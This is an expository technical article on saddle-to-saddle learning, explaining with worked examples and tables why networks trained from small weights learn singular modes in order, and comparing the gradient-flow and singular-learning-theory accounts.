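# Saddle-to-saddle learning: why networks trained from small weights learn simple solutions first

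## Learning in steps, and two explanations of the order

Neural networks trained from very small starting weights often learn in steps, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle learning or incremental learning. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In saddle-to-saddle learning, the loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops quickly, and then stays flat again at a lower level. At each drop the network learns one more piece of the solution, usually starting with simple pieces and moving to more complex ones.

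This pattern may help explain why large networks often predict well on new data, even though they can fit random labels. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, describe a leading hypothesis that gradient descent, the standard training method, goes through candidate solutions in increasing order of complexity. If so, it would reach a simple solution that fits the data before a complicated one.

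There are two explanations of why networks learn the simple pieces of a solution first. The dynamical explanation is that every piece starts out tiny and grows during training, and the pieces that grow faster are learned earlier. The Bayesian explanation is that the order comes from a tradeoff between fit and complexity, which determines which solutions are most probable after a given amount of data. With little data, a simple solution that fits roughly is more probable than a complex one that fits well. With more data, the better fit outweighs the added complexity.

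### One staircase, step by step

Linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another, learn in the clearest steps. A two-layer linear network computes UVᵀx, so it can learn only a single matrix, the product UVᵀ. To describe which parts of a matrix are learned first, we can use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a positive number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1 has three modes, one per coordinate, with those entries as singular values.

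Suppose that matrix is the target, and suppose training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights then obey a differential equation, dw/dt = −dL/dw. (For the loss L = w²/2 the solution is w(t) = w(0)e⁻ᵗ, a smooth slide towards zero.) Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analyse this case for inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. In the limit of vanishing starting weights, a mode with singular value σ appears at time log(1/ρ)/(2σ), where ρ measures the square of the starting weights' size. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives this staircase for the example:

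| Plateau | What the network computes | Loss | Ends at time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero for every input | 7 | about 3.1 |
| 2 | the first coordinate only | 2.5 | about 4.6 |
| 3 | the first two coordinates | 0.5 | about 9.2 |
| 4 | the whole target | 0 | – |

The loss is half the sum of the squares of the singular values the network has not yet learned. Throughout the second plateau, the network gets the first coordinate right and outputs zero for the other two.

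In simulations with 24 and 96 input dimensions, Martin and colleagues found that the loss curve came closer to the ideal staircase as they shrank ρ. The steps require gaps between the singular values. When the matrices grow without limit and the singular values fill a whole interval, the steps merge into one continuous descent, though the network still learns the largest values first. Early on the first plateau, while the loss is flat, the weights already turn towards the target's singular directions but remain tiny.

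### Growth out of a saddle

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so that gradient flow started exactly there never moves. For L = w²/2 the only one is w = 0, a minimum. A saddle is a critical point from which some direction still leads downhill. The smallest network that has one consists of two weights, u and v, with a single positive number s as its target:

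L(u, v) = ½(s − uv)²

Both derivatives are zero at u = v = 0. The loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases.

With small initialization, training starts near this point. The product uv is then negligible compared with s, so the equations of motion become du/dt ≈ sv and dv/dt ≈ su, and the sum u + v grows as e^(st). Growing from size ε to order one takes a time of about log(1/ε)/s, after which the product levels off along a roughly logistic curve. With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, this growth takes about 7 units of time, and the loss hardly changes for most of it. With both weights starting at 0.5, it takes less than one unit, and there is no clear plateau.

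Full-size networks behave similarly. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) raised the scale of the random starting weights step by step and found that the plateaus shortened. Networks that start from large random weights generally don't learn in steps. The plateaus fade before the order does, so at intermediate scales the network still learns roughly from simple to complex, but without long pauses.

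The modes are learned in order because they grow exponentially at different rates. If two modes with singular values 3 and 1 both start at size 0.001, the stronger one reaches size one at time 2.3, when the weaker one has grown only to 0.01. In general, when the strongest mode reaches order one, the next is still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), as Zhang and colleagues prove for random starting weights. This goes to zero with ε whenever s₂ is smaller than s₁, so the network passes close to a point where the first mode is complete and everything else is near zero. That point is again a saddle, because the second mode can still grow and lower the loss, and the network stays near it until the second mode has grown.

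One can test this explanation by changing the data. If all singular values are equal, no mode grows faster than the others, and the intermediate plateaus should disappear. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of linear networks, only the first plateau, the escape from zero, remained. Other architectures need a different version of the argument, since in some of them a hidden unit gets ahead of the others because it starts with a larger weight, and equal singular values do not remove the steps. The mathematical results cover fewer cases than the simulations. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and describes proving the result for all of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

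### A trade between fit and complexity

The Bayesian account has no trajectory. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density that says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. After n samples, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · e^(−nLₙ(w))

Here Lₙ(w) is the negative log probability that the network with weights w gives to each observation, averaged over the samples. For outputs with Gaussian noise of unit variance, this is half the mean squared error plus a constant.

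To compare solutions, one divides the weights into regions and adds up the posterior weight of each. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of that total, before normalization:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)) dw

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. If one region's free energy is 5 lower than another's, it holds e⁵, or about 150, times as much probability. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that the free energy over all weights is exactly the sum of two terms. The first is the posterior average of nLₙ, which measures fit, and the second is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much the data changed the distribution over weights.

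For large n the statistician Sumio Watanabe found a much more usable form, the central formula of what he called singular learning theory:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

L is the loss at the best point of the region. The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m describe the shape of the loss around the region's best points. The formula leaves out terms that stay bounded as n grows.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the best value by less than ε. For small ε, this volume behaves like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1), which defines λ and m. In the integral above, weights whose loss exceeds the best value by much more than 1/n contribute little, because the exponential shrinks rapidly as the loss grows. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n), and taking minus the logarithm of this product gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy.

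The simplest case is w². It stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval whose length is of order ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the length is of order ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With two weights and the loss (uv)², the optimal set consists of both axes, and near-optimal weights fill a thin cross around them. On the square from −1 to 1 the area of that cross is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent gives λ = 1/2, and the extra logarithm gives m = 2. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses this cross to show how a loss can have far more near-optimal weights than a count of its parameters suggests. An ordinary bowl, u² + v², makes the contrast plain:

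| Loss | λ | m | Share of weights within 10⁻⁴ | Share within 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| (uv)² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| u² + v² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |

In an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, so the formula penalizes every parameter. Where many settings of the weights compute the same function, λ is smaller and so is the penalty. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error is halved. A solution with small λ is simple in the sense that it needs few of these extra bits.

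As a numerical example of this trade-off, suppose solution A has a loss 0.1 higher than solution B, but λ is 1 for A and 3 for B, with m = 1 for both. Ignoring constants, their free energies are equal when 0.1n = 2 log n, which happens near n = 90. A has about 17 times the posterior probability of B at 50 samples, but B has about 12,000 times that of A at 200. The posterior probability shifts from A to B as n grows, without anything moving through the space of weights.

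A related account replaces probabilities with code lengths. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the hypothesis and one of the data given the hypothesis. A complex feature lengthens the first description but can shorten the second by more when there is enough data. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, the features that trained networks relied on changed with the size of the data set as they would for optimal compressors. This supports the trade-off as a description of what networks have learned by the end of training at different sample sizes, but it is weaker evidence about the order of learning within a single run.

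### What would count as agreement

Both research programmes are active. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count deep linear networks among the solvable cases on which such a theory can build, and describe singular learning theory as a neighbouring approach with the same goal and different tools. This does not settle whether the two explain the same staircase, and they might be related in several ways.

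The two explanations might agree only on the order. The solutions that training passes through would then match those the posterior favours as n grows, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Rising complexity in both is weak evidence of such a match. Training lowers the loss, and solutions with lower loss usually need more structure, so complexity would rise under almost any explanation. Finding the same solutions in the same sequence would be stronger evidence. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) saw the loss fall in steps while an estimate of λ rose, but still wrote that jumps of the posterior and jumps during training need not be related. The posterior can shift between distant regions, while gradient descent has to follow a path from one to the other.

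A shared cause is a stronger claim, and it is hard to state because one explanation describes steps over training time and the other describes steps over sample size. In the linear network above, the sample size enters only through the target matrix. If that matrix stays fixed, training goes through the same steps with a thousand samples as with a billion, but at a billion the posterior would already be concentrated on the full solution. For the Bayesian account to explain the steps, training time would have to act like a growing sample size. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues call the link to stochastic gradient descent conjectural in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), and Levine lists it as an open problem.

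Watanabe's formula applies to a region whose best point is a minimum. Every neighbourhood of a saddle contains points with lower loss, so the formula does not apply directly to the saddles where training pauses. Using it there requires an extra step, such as treating the networks of each rank as a separate model.

A sharper test is to change the training method, which the posterior does not depend on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) summarises results by Vasudeva and colleagues in which spectral gradient descent, a simplified relative of the Muon optimizer, learns all singular directions of a linear network at once and avoids the saddles. The data, the network and any prior are unchanged, but the network no longer learns the directions one after another. The posterior alone therefore cannot determine the order in which a network learns, though this does not refute a conjecture specifically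 about stochastic gradient descent.

The two explanations would conflict if they predicted different orders for the same pieces. In a linear network the orders can hardly differ, because a mode with a larger singular value both grows faster and removes more loss, and the learning coefficient rises with rank. In other networks, a simple rule can be slow to learn. For example, a rule that takes few weights to express but gives almost no gradient when the weights are small would come early in the order predicted by free energy, but late in training.

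## Deep linear networks learn one singular direction at a time

Stacking linear layers doesn't let a network compute anything new, because a product of matrices is a matrix, but it does change how the network learns. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance, as in the earlier example. Let s be the singular value of one mode of the target, and let w be the strength that this mode has reached in the network. In a single-layer network, gradient flow gives dw/dt = s − w, so a mode that starts from zero is half learned at time log 2, about 0.69, whether s is 3 or 1. A two-layer network learns the stronger modes first because its matrix is written as a product, even though it can compute the same functions if its hidden layer is wide enough.

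### The mode equation

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case for a special class of starting weights. With whitened inputs and squared error, the data affect training only through one matrix, the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. This matrix is the target, and its singular value decomposition gives modes with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. For each mode i, let aᵢ be the vector of weights leading from its input direction into the hidden units, and bᵢ the vector leading from the hidden units to its output direction. The network's strength for that mode is the dot product aᵢ·bᵢ, and the loss becomes

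L = ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

The first sum makes the two vectors of a mode grow and turn towards each other until their product equals the target strength. The second sum penalizes crosstalk, in which an input along one mode's direction produces output along another's. It pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles.

Crosstalk makes the equations hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights without any. In an aligned start, aᵢ and bᵢ point the same way and are perpendicular to the vectors of every other mode. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement, and each mode then evolves as if the others did not exist. Only the lengths a and b of its two vectors change:

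da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

These are the equations of the two-weight network from the previous section. They never change the quantity a² − b², because a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab). If the weights start balanced, with a = b, they therefore stay balanced. The strength w = ab then obeys

dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w) = 2(s − w)w

The exact solution is a logistic curve:

w(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/w(0))

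The mode is half learned when w = s/2, which happens at time log(s/w(0) − 1)/(2s). For singular values 3, 2 and 1 and a starting strength of 0.0001, these times are about 1.7, 2.5 and 4.6. The next table compares this starting strength with a larger and a smaller one.

| Start w(0) | Half-learned, s = 3 | s = 2 | s = 1 | Progress of the second mode when the first is 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
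| 10⁻² | 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 49% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 17% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 1% |

In every row, each mode takes the same time to rise from 10% to 90%. That time is log(81)/(2s), or 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2 units for the three modes. A smaller w(0) only delays the rises, and it delays the weak modes more than the strong ones. Dividing w(0) by 10,000 delays the first mode by 1.5 units and the last by 4.6, which separates rises that used to overlap. At 10⁻⁴ the first two rises still overlap.

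Ordinary random weights are neither aligned nor balanced. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features. They generated the features by a branching process on a tree, so that the patterns fell into nested categories. Starting from small random weights, linear networks followed the logistic curves closely, but competition between modes caused some delay. Networks with a smooth nonlinearity (tanh) behaved similarly, though the researchers warned that this probably depended on the task.

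### What depth changes

With N layers, again aligned and balanced, each mode is a product of N equal numbers, and its strength obeys

dw/dt = N·w^(2 − 2/N)·(s − w)

For N = 1 and N = 2, this reduces to the two equations above. With three or more layers, early growth is faster than exponential. If a is a mode's weight in each layer, so that w = aᴺ, then da/dt is roughly s·a^(N − 1) while the mode is small. The relative growth rate of a, s·a^(N − 2), therefore rises as the mode grows, so a mode that is slightly ahead widens its lead.

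Suppose a three-layer network is learning two modes with singular values 3 and 2. The approximate equation implies that when the first mode takes off, the second mode's weights have only tripled, however small they were at the start. In a two-layer network, the second mode's weights have by then grown two thirds of the way to order one on a logarithmic scale. Two-layer networks therefore need much smaller initial weights than three-layer networks to learn in clean steps.

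Gissin and colleagues call the learning of two modes incremental if, at some moment, the stronger one has reached a large fraction of its target while the weaker one is still below a small fraction of its own. They bounded the largest initialization for which this happens. Let r be the ratio of the stronger singular value to the weaker. For two layers, the largest allowed initialization shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1), so it becomes extremely small when the singular values are close together. For three or more layers, it shrinks only as a power of r − 1. The values in the table below come from solving the depth equation with the weaker singular value set to 1, using their definition with fractions of 90% and 10%.

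| Ratio of singular values | Largest w(0), two layers | Largest w(0), three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 |
| 1.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 |
| 1.1 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, each layer's weight has to be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in the two-layer network, which no one would pick in practice. In the three-layer network it only has to be 0.045, an ordinary value. Gissin and colleagues also proved that the exponential requirement for two layers still holds when gradient descent with a moderate step size replaces gradient flow.

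Deeper networks have cleaner steps but longer plateaus. With N ≥ 3 layers and initial weights of size ε, the time to learn the first mode grows like ε^(−(N − 2)), compared with log(1/ε) for two layers. If every weight in the example starts at 0.001, the strongest mode is half learned at time 2.5 or so with two layers and at about 330 with three.

This slowdown depends on what one holds fixed. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, starting every mode at an overall strength of 0.001 and tuning the learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. With 100 layers, an overall strength of 0.001 means a weight of about 0.93 in each layer, so the individual layers did not start small.

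### Random directions line up before they grow

The derivation above needed aligned weights. A random start mixes all the modes, but the mixing fades early if the start is small enough.

Martin and colleagues calculated how fast the weights rotate during the first plateau in a two-layer network with whitened inputs. They started the second layer at zero and gave the first layer random perpendicular columns with squared length 2ρ. Training amplifies the component along a target direction with singular value σ by a factor of about e^(2σt), so strong directions soon dominate weak ones. The squared error in the network's top k directions falls at least as fast as e^(−2(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t). In the example with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the gap between neighboring values is 1, so this bound falls about sevenfold per unit of time.

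The directions turn at a rate that does not depend on ρ, so if ρ is small enough, they settle before the first mode appears. The two layers start unbalanced, but gradient flow conserves the imbalance, so it stays of order ρ and becomes negligible compared with a mode that has grown.

The resulting theorem describes the whole training path and yields the staircase in the previous section's table, provided the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are modes. In the limit of small ρ, each mode is either fully learned or absent, so stopping early limits the rank. Early stopping has a similar effect in ordinary linear regression, which also fits the strongest directions of the data first, but the weaker directions appear gradually. Martin and colleagues point out that the sharp cutoff helps prediction only if the strong directions reflect a real signal. If noise in the sample produces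 a large singular value, the network learns that mode just as early.

That theorem describes a limit. A result in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) lets us determine how small the start has to be in a given case. Min and Vidal studied a symmetric version of the problem, in which the network computes UUᵀ and the target is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. For aligned starts, they derived explicit time windows during which the network stays within a chosen error of the best rank-k approximation. They also extended the analysis to general starts.

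For singular values 3, 2 and 1, a start of 10⁻⁸ and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives these windows:

| What the network approximates | From time | To time |
|---|---|---|
| First mode only | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| First two modes | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Whole target | 11.5 | – |

The formula guarantees a window for every rank if the starting scale is below about 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁴, the network never comes within 0.1 of the rank-one solution, because the second mode passes 0.1 when the first is only about half learned. So even at a starting scale as small as 10⁻⁴, it is an idealization to say that the network pauses at one simple solution after another.

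### The greedy algorithm behind the steps

So far the loss has compared the network's matrix with a fully known target, whose modes fix the order in advance. In matrix completion, where the data reveal only some entries of the target, there are no such modes to consult. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, asked which path gradient flow follows in that case. They considered symmetric matrices W = UUᵀ with any smooth convex loss f(W), and argued that gradient flow from vanishing weights imitates a simple procedure, greedy low-rank learning:

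1. Start at W = 0.
2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece to W lowers the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of −∇f(W), the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W.
3. If the top eigenvalue isn't positive, stop, because W already minimizes the loss.
4. Otherwise add one column to U, a tiny multiple of that eigenvector, and run gradient descent on all columns until they stop moving. Then go back to step 2.

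If the target is fully known, −∇f(0) is a multiple of the target, and k rounds of the procedure produce the target's k strongest modes. If entries are missing, the directions found in earlier rounds can shift to accommodate the new one, because the fourth step adjusts all columns. An older greedy method, rank-one matrix pursuit, keeps the old directions fixed and refits only their coefficients. Li and colleagues found that their procedure recovered the true matrix better than this older method when that matrix had low rank.

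Gradient flow should behave this way because of the same exponential race as before. While W is tiny, ∇f(W) barely differs from ∇f(0), so U obeys the linear equation dU/dt = −∇f(0)·U. The component of U along each eigenvector of −∇f(0) grows exponentially at a rate equal to that eigenvector's eigenvalue μ. This is a continuous form of power iteration, which finds a matrix's top eigenvector by multiplying by the matrix repeatedly. If the top eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, U is almost exactly rank one by the time it is large enough for the approximation to fail. U then follows the path of a rank-one model to that model's resting point, where the gradient has a new top eigenvector and the race starts again.

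For the first round, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow, after a shift in time, converges to the greedy path as the initial weights shrink, provided there is a gap between the top eigenvalue and the next. If the rank-one resting point already minimizes the loss, training also ends there. For later rounds, they proved that gradient flow leaves the resting point the way the procedure does if it arrives there with some component along the top escape direction, but they did not prove that it always has such a component.

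They also tested the full path on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three with 30% of its entries visible. Over 20 random starts at each scale, the gradient descent path got closer to the greedy path as the starting weights got smaller.

The first-round theorem was enough to refute a 2017 conjecture that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The counterexample is a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. The remaining entries can be filled in to give a rank-two matrix with nuclear norm 400 or a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow finds the rank-one matrix, even though its entries are as large as 10,000.

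The measure of complexity that increases along the training path is thus rank, not norm. The learning coefficient in the Bayesian account also tracks rank. If training had favored small norms instead, the two accounts would have had different notions of simplicity.

Li and colleagues also proved a matrix version of the depth effect. If the network starts at a small multiple α of the identity matrix and a rank-one solution exists, a network with three or more layers passes within a distance of order α of that solution. With two layers, the distance is again of order α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), which is much larger than α when the top two eigenvalues, μ₁ and μ₂, are close. More than three layers brought little further improvement.

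### The first escape and the rest of the path

For deep networks, that result still relies on carefully chosen initial weights. Jacot, Ged and colleagues dropped this requirement in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). They drew every weight independently from a Gaussian, scaled them by a small factor ε, and allowed any number of layers and a general convex loss on the network's matrix.

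Their theorem describes how the network escapes the origin. It assumes that the gradient of the loss at the zero matrix has a unique largest singular value. As ε goes to zero, the path of the whole network, suitably shifted in time, converges to that of a network with one unit in each hidden layer. The random start affects only how this one-unit network is embedded in the large one, and the possible embeddings differ by rotations of the hidden layers. The path then approaches a resting point of rank one, which is a saddle unless it minimizes the loss.

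The proof approximates the loss near the origin with the first terms of its Taylor expansion, whose fastest escape routes have an explicit form. Jacot and colleagues then show that each sufficiently fast escape route of the true loss matches exactly one route of the approximation. They also prove that training doesn't get stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. For networks with up to three layers, this holds with probability one. For deeper networks, they guarantee only a probability of at least one half, though they expect the result to always hold.

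They conjecture that this process repeats. The network would leave the rank-one saddle along the path of a network with two units per hidden layer, approach a rank-two saddle, and continue until it reaches a minimum. In one of their experiments, a four-layer network with hidden layers of 100 units completed a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three. The loss plateaued three times, and the network's path stayed close to the one predicted by a greedy procedure of the kind Li and colleagues had proposed.

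In another experiment, networks had to recover a rank-one 30 × 30 matrix from 20% of its entries. The test error fell towards zero when the starting weights were small. Networks in the large-weight regime ended with almost full rank and did no better than predicting zero for every entry.

Repeating the argument for the origin at each later saddle does not prove the conjecture, for two reasons. The first is that the path could in principle reach the next saddle with no component along the best escape direction. The random Gaussian initialization makes a bad escape direction from the origin unlikely, but nothing later in training is random. Jacot and colleagues note that adding a little noise near each saddle would solve this problem, but that changes the algorithm.

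The second obstacle, which arises only with three or more layers, is that the Taylor argument for the origin doesn't carry over directly to a rank-one saddle. Near the origin, the loss has a simple form because it depends on a product of N small weights. At a rank-one saddle, some weights are already large, and the loss curves upwards in some directions while being nearly flat along the directions that lead away from the saddle.

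Part of the conjectured picture has since been proved. For two layers, whitened inputs and squared error, Martin and colleagues' result covers every step from a random start, and they credit earlier papers with describing the same mechanism from other starts. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves the whole path for diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. The proof covers general two-layer versions and deep ones with generic starting directions.

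For fully connected networks with three or more layers, the steps after the first remain a conjecture when the starting weights are random. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the sequence of saddles as an empirical observation, and notes that random Gaussian weights do not satisfy the balance condition behind the classic exact solutions. Martin and colleagues cite simulations of deep networks with one output in which the directions still line up before the strengths grow, but without the wide separation in time that the two-layer proof relies on. They list a rigorous account of that ordering as an open problem. Their own proof also needs whitened inputs, because correlations among the inputs can otherwise affect which direction is learned next.

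## Where the saddles lie: low-rank solutions inside a larger network

Training slows down wherever the gradient is close to zero, so plateaus can occur near a network's critical points. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) lists these points for linear networks with two layers of weights. At each one, the network fits some of the target's modes exactly and does not fit the rest at all.

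### Every critical point fits a subset of the modes

Let A be the matrix of first-layer weights, B the matrix of second-layer weights and S the target. The inputs are again whitened, and the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of the error E = S − BA. Gradient flow is then

dA/dt = BᵀE

dB/dt = EAᵀ

At a critical point, both right-hand sides are zero. BᵀE = 0 means the error is perpendicular to every output the second layer can produce, so BA = PS, where P is the projection onto the output directions that B can reach. Multiplying EAᵀ = 0 by Bᵀ on the right gives SSᵀP = PSSᵀP. The right-hand side is symmetric, so the left-hand side is too, which means P commutes with SSᵀ. If the singular values of S are all different and none is zero, P must project onto some of the target's own output directions. The network's matrix PS therefore contains each of the target's modes either at full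 strength or not at all.

Baldi and Hornik proved this for correlated inputs as well. The modes are then the principal components of the best linear predictions, the directions in which these predictions vary most. If there are k hidden units and more than k modes, the minimum fits the k strongest modes. Every other critical point is a saddle. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* (2017) extends the proof that there are no bad local minima to networks with one hidden layer of any width and to arbitrary data. Kawaguchi proved the same for linear networks of any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016).

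Suppose the target has two modes, with singular values 3 and 1, and the network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It has eight weights and four kinds of critical point:

| Modes fitted | Loss | Independent downhill directions | Dimension of the set of such points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| weaker only | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| stronger only | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

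The number of downhill directions is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Some of these directions add a mode. Each unused hidden unit can start to carry each missing mode, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such directions at the origin, where two units are unused and two modes are missing, and one when the network has already fitted a mode. Other directions swap a mode for a stronger one. If the network fits only the weaker mode, tilting its output direction u₂ slightly towards the stronger mode's direction u₁, to u₂ + εu₁, and refitting the first layer lowers the loss by 4ε²/(1 + ε²). Baldi and Hornik used this tilt to show that there is always a downhill direction when the network has fitted the wrong modes.

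*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) gives a general formula for the number of downhill directions in linear networks that learn to reproduce their inputs under a penalty on large weights. With k hidden units and ℓ of m modes fitted, there are (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ) downhill directions that add a mode, plus one for each pair of a fitted mode and a stronger unfitted one. The same formula holds here without the penalty. With three hidden units and singular values 3, 2 and 1, the points on the staircase have 9, 4, 1 and 0 downhill directions.

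Baldi, in *Linear Learning*, argued that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because they have fewer downhill directions. The number of downhill directions does fall along the staircase, but elsewhere a saddle with lower loss can have more of them. With singular values 3, 1 and 0.5, fitting only the strongest mode gives a loss of 0.625 and four downhill directions, while fitting only the two weaker ones gives a loss of 4.5 and three. The length of a plateau also depends more on how steep the steepest downhill direction is than on how many there are. In the staircase example, the fastest growth rates at the three saddles are 3, 2 and 1.

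### Why the saddles form sets

For any invertible matrix C, replacing A by CA and B by BC⁻¹ leaves the product BA unchanged. Most critical points therefore belong to continuous families. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) contrasts this with a single-layer linear network, whose optimum is one isolated point.

In the two-mode example, suppose a network fits only the stronger mode. Let the vector α hold the weights from the first input to the two hidden units, and let β hold the weights from the hidden units to the first output. All other weights are zero, and the dot product α·β must equal 3. Since α and β have four entries in total, this one constraint leaves a three-dimensional set of such networks.

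Other weights compute the same map but are not critical points. Suppose the second hidden unit receives nothing from the inputs but has a nonzero weight to the second output. The map is unchanged, but connecting the second input to this unit lowers the loss to first order, so the gradient is not zero. The weights that compute this map form two four-dimensional sheets, one where A can have rank two and one where B can, and the critical points are exactly the points where the sheets intersect.

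Small initialization narrows the set further because it keeps the layers almost balanced, so α is close to β when the network nears the saddle. The reachable points therefore lie close to a circle of radius √3, and the random initial weights determine which of them the network approaches.

The full fits form two separate pieces, because A must be invertible and its determinant can be positive or negative. More generally, *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) shows that the weights producing a given map of the highest rank the network can reach form 2ᵇ connected pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers that have the network's minimum width.

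### How the ranks fit together

In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) sort all weight settings, critical or not, by rank pattern. A rank pattern lists the rank of each layer's matrix and of each product of consecutive layers' matrices. All settings with the same pattern form a stratum, and changing basis at the input, output and hidden layers can turn any setting in a stratum into any other.

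For two layers, the pattern consists of the ranks of A, B and BA. The 2-2-2 network has ten possible patterns. The origin has pattern (0, 0, 0), both kinds of one-mode saddle have pattern (1, 1, 1), and the full fits have pattern (2, 2, 2). The strata with these three patterns have dimensions 0, 6 and 8, respectively.

A small enough change to a matrix can raise its rank but cannot lower it. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and δ has rank two for every nonzero δ, and rank one only in the limit as δ goes to zero. The closure of a stratum consists of the stratum and all limits of its points. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi restate an older theorem that one stratum lies in the closure of another exactly when each of its ranks is no larger than the corresponding rank of the other. So (0, 0, 0) lies in the closure of (1, 1, 1), which lies in the closure of (2, 2, 2), and a network on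 a lower step has networks of the next rank arbitrarily close to it.

Points where BA has the same rank can lie in different strata. The product is zero when A = 0, when B = 0, or when both matrices have rank one and B maps every output of A to zero. These three cases give sets of dimensions 4, 4 and 5, which meet at the origin. The dimensions matter for the learning coefficients in the Bayesian account, but for gradient flow with a full-rank target, the origin is the only critical point in these sets.

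### Strict and non-strict saddles

A saddle is strict if the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, and non-strict if it has none. One weight per layer is enough to see how depth changes the saddle at the origin:

Two layers: ½(s − uv)² = ½s² − s·uv + ½(uv)²

Three layers: ½(s − uvw)² = ½s² − s·uvw + ½(uvw)²

With two layers, the term −s·uv is quadratic, and the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues s and −s. With three layers, the lowest-order term is cubic, so the Hessian there is zero and the origin is a non-strict saddle. For full matrices with N layers, Jacot and colleagues note that the first N − 1 derivatives vanish at the origin, so small weights take much longer to escape it in deeper networks.

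The same map can occur at both types of saddle. In the three-layer example, the weights u = w = 0 and v = 1 also give a critical point where the output is zero. But the loss near this point contains the quadratic term −s·uw, so this saddle is strict. The middle weight v is already nonzero, so only u and w need to grow.

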